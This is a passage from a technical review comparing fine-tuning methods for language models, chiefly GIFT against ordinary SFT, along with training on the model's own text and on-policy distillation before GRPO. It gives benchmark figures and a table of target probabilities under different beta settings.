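GIFT finished 4.5 and 5.0 points ahead of ordinary SFT. On tests outside mathematics and programming, it led by 4.3 points on Qwen and 8.3 on Llama. DFT finished behind ordinary SFT on both models.

It is unclear why GIFT works, because its targets are hardly softer than ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues set β to 20 for Qwen and 10 for Llama, which multiplies the odds of the example's token by about 485 million and 22,000 respectively. The table shows the resulting target probability for that token.

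| Base model's probability | Target, β = 10 | Target, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.001 | 0.957 | 1.000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.181 | 1.000 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.002 | 0.980 |

On Qwen, the target is almost one-hot unless the base model gave the example's token a probability below one in ten million. Such tokens should be very rare in a sensible solution, so GIFT should have trained Qwen almost exactly as ordinary SFT does. On Llama, GIFT does soften the target, but only for tokens to which the base model gave a very low probability.

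On Qwen, mixing 1% of the base model's distribution into the target preserved far more of the alternatives than GIFT did, but gained only 0.4 points. Raising the share to 10% lowered accuracy on both models. If GIFT succeeded because it preserves alternatives, this baseline should have done better.

The scores before GRPO are inconclusive. On Qwen, GIFT's pass@8 on four mathematics benchmarks was 63.2%, compared with 58.0% for ordinary SFT. This could reflect greater variety, but nearly all of the gap comes from six of the 60 AIME problems. On Llama, where the targets really were softer, pass@8 was almost the same, at 44.9% for GIFT and 44.3% for SFT. Training each version several times would show how much of GIFT's lead is due to chance.

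GIFT also needs more computing resources than a weighting method because it uses the base model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Zhao and colleagues tested it only on these two models and chose β separately for each using a few trial runs.

### Training on the model's own text

Weighting can only partly remove the mismatch because, as *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out, the prefixes still come from the examples, whatever weights the tokens have. A model trained this way never practises continuing from its own mistakes. Another option is to change the text itself. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to rewrite examples in a style closer to its own, although they test its effect on forgetting rather than on later reinforcement learning.

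Training on the model's own text doesn't always help. *POPE* (2026), which deals with very hard problems, describes SFT on responses that began with a short piece of a reference solution and continued with the model's own correct reasoning. Although the model had written most of this text, its entropy still collapsed, and reinforcement learning from this checkpoint solved fewer of the hard problems than the paper's method, which avoids SFT. Imitating a small set of fixed responses can evidently make a model's outputs less varied, even when the responses are mostly its own text.

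On-policy distillation goes further by having the model write its own responses while a larger model supplies target probabilities for each token. The model therefore trains on its own prefixes, as in reinforcement learning. In *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, using distillation instead of SFT as the first stage left entropy much higher. After GRPO, the distilled model's best accuracy on geometry problems was 53.6%, compared with 53.8% and 53.1% for two SFT versions. Distillation had no clear advantage even though it covered all 2,101 training problems, while SFT covered only the 807 that the larger model could solve. Specialised methods for the same model also score between 53% and 55% on this benchmark, so it may leave little room for any first stage to make a difference.
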